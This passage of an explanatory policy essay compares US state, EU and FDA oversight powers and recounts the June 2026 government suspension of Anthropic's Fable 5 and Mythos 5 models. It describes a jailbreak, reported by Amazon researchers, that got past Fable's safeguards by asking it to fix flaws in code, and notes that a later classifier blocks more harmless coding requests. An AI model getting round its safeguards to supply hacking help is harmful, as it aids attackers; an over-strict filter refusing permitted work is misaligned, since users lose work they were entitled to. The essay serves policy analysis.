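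New York's RAISE Act uses similar definitions and takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 adds the yearly audits that start in 2028.

Other laws cover some of the harms that these three omit. California has rules for companion chatbots, and injured people can sue. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. A regulator can thus use general consumer law to demand answers about ordinary harms, though the companies' replies are not automatically public.

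In early December 2026, Congress was considering several bills on frontier AI and had passed none. The twice-yearly reviews in the draft Great American AI Act could reveal faults in released models, but someone would still need the authority to make the developer fix them. Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department control foreigners' remote access to technology already under export rules.

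The table compares these laws with the FDA's powers.

| Law | Which risks count | Who may look | Who must respond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US drug law since 2007 | Any serious side effect | The FDA, manufacturers, doctors, patients and researchers | The manufacturer, usually within 30 days of the FDA's notice about a label |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Systemic risks | The AI Office and its experts; evaluators whom the developer admits | The developer, if the AI Office asks |
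| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks | Officials, using developers' reports and reports from the public | The developer must report incidents, but the state can't order repairs |
| New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophic risks | A new state office, using developers' reports | The developer must report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Catastrophic risks | An auditor whom the developer hires | The developer must arrange a yearly audit |

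None of the AI laws requires a developer to reply to an outside reviewer. The EU's code comes closest, because signatories must gather relevant research and take it into account when they estimate systemic risks. But they don't have to tell the reviewer or the public what they decided.

### The June 2026 suspension

The US government forced two AI models offline in June 2026, although it had no law on recalling them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter barring foreign nationals from using either model without a government license, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

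The evidence came from researchers at Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service and also develops its own. They had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the finding to the Treasury secretary, and the order came after a 24-hour scramble.

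Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the government's letter gave no details of the danger and officials had offered only verbal evidence. It describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that many weaker models found the same flaws. Fable had also written code to exploit one of the flaws, and every other model Anthropic tried could do this too, including its small Haiku 4.5.

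The administration gave a different account. Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the examples in the report were not very dangerous, but they don't rule out that the technique could do something worse. A neutral tester could have given the same difficult hacking tasks to Mythos, to Fable, and to Fable with the technique. If the technique brought Fable's results close to those of Mythos, the government was right to worry. CAISI tested Fable's old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is somewhat reassuring because CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, but it would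 be more reassuring if CAISI had published its results.

**The legal basis.** The Commerce Department often sends companies private letters saying they need a license for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that these letters usually concern sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China. A letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

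*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but notes that nobody had used these grounds for a worldwide restriction before.

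It was also unclear whether using a chatbot from abroad is an export, because the user receives answers while the model stays on its server. The department had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The Remote Access Security Act suggests that some members of Congress think the department needs a new power to control such use.

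Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, reports in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the company dropped the case after access returned. No court decided the question, so the government could try the same legal argument again.

On 26 June the department let selected US organizations use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for that model. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and public access to Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks dangerous requests. The company reports that the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases.

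Everyone lost access during the suspension, including Americans, whom the order did not mention. The partners using Mythos to find and repair flaws in important software lost it for at least two weeks. Legion told the court that the restriction threatened its existence, though a company suing for relief has reason to emphasize its losses. Some harm continued after the suspension, because the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. CyberScoop also expects the classifier to make Fable harder to use for defending computer systems. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published an estimate of the total harm, or of the attacks the suspension may have prevented.

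Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military could use its models. In August, a federal judge ruled that the label was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The ruling gives critics of the June order more reason to suspect political retaliation, but it concerned a different department and decision. Just Security suggested that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by publishing the nature of the threat, what a company must do to remove it, and whether other models might face the same treatment.

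Rasser argues that the process was faulty even if the government's technical case was sound. Officials acted on one company's claims about another company's product, and it is unclear whether anyone independent had checked them. He wants Congress to create an agency to review the security of AI models, with emergency powers designed for the purpose and safeguards against industry capture. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law that makes the process transparent and fair.

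The government's best defense is that it had to act quickly. If the technique had really given millions of people a Mythos-level hacking tool, the month of discussion that drug manufacturers get would have been far too slow. Officials sometimes have to act before they know all the facts. That justifies a short suspension, but it doesn't explain why the government gave Anthropic so little information or why the suspension covered uses unrelated to hacking. An export control was also a poor tool, since it restricts who may use a model but doesn't repair a faulty safeguard.

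Officials would also find it easier to choose a proportionate response if they had an agreed way to judge how serious a fault is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one for "jailbreaks", techniques for getting around a model's safeguards, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each technique on four points:

- how much it adds to what attackers can already do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
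- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily people can find it

By Anthropic's account, the June technique would score low on the first point. It might score high on the last two, because asking a model to fix some code takes little skill. The overall score would depend on how much weight each point gets, and a developer has an obvious interest in that score. The scale covers only jailbreaks, so it would not help with a fault like sycophancy.

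A better law could let officials suspend a dangerous feature immediately, for perhaps seven days. They would have to give the developer their evidence in writing at once, and an independent tester would try to reproduce the problem that week. The suspension would end unless the tester confirmed the danger, and the developer could appeal to a court. In the June case, officials might have blocked Fable's cybersecurity functions for a week while people kept using it for everything else. This would have required Anthropic to separate those functions from the rest, which its classifiers already do imperfectly.
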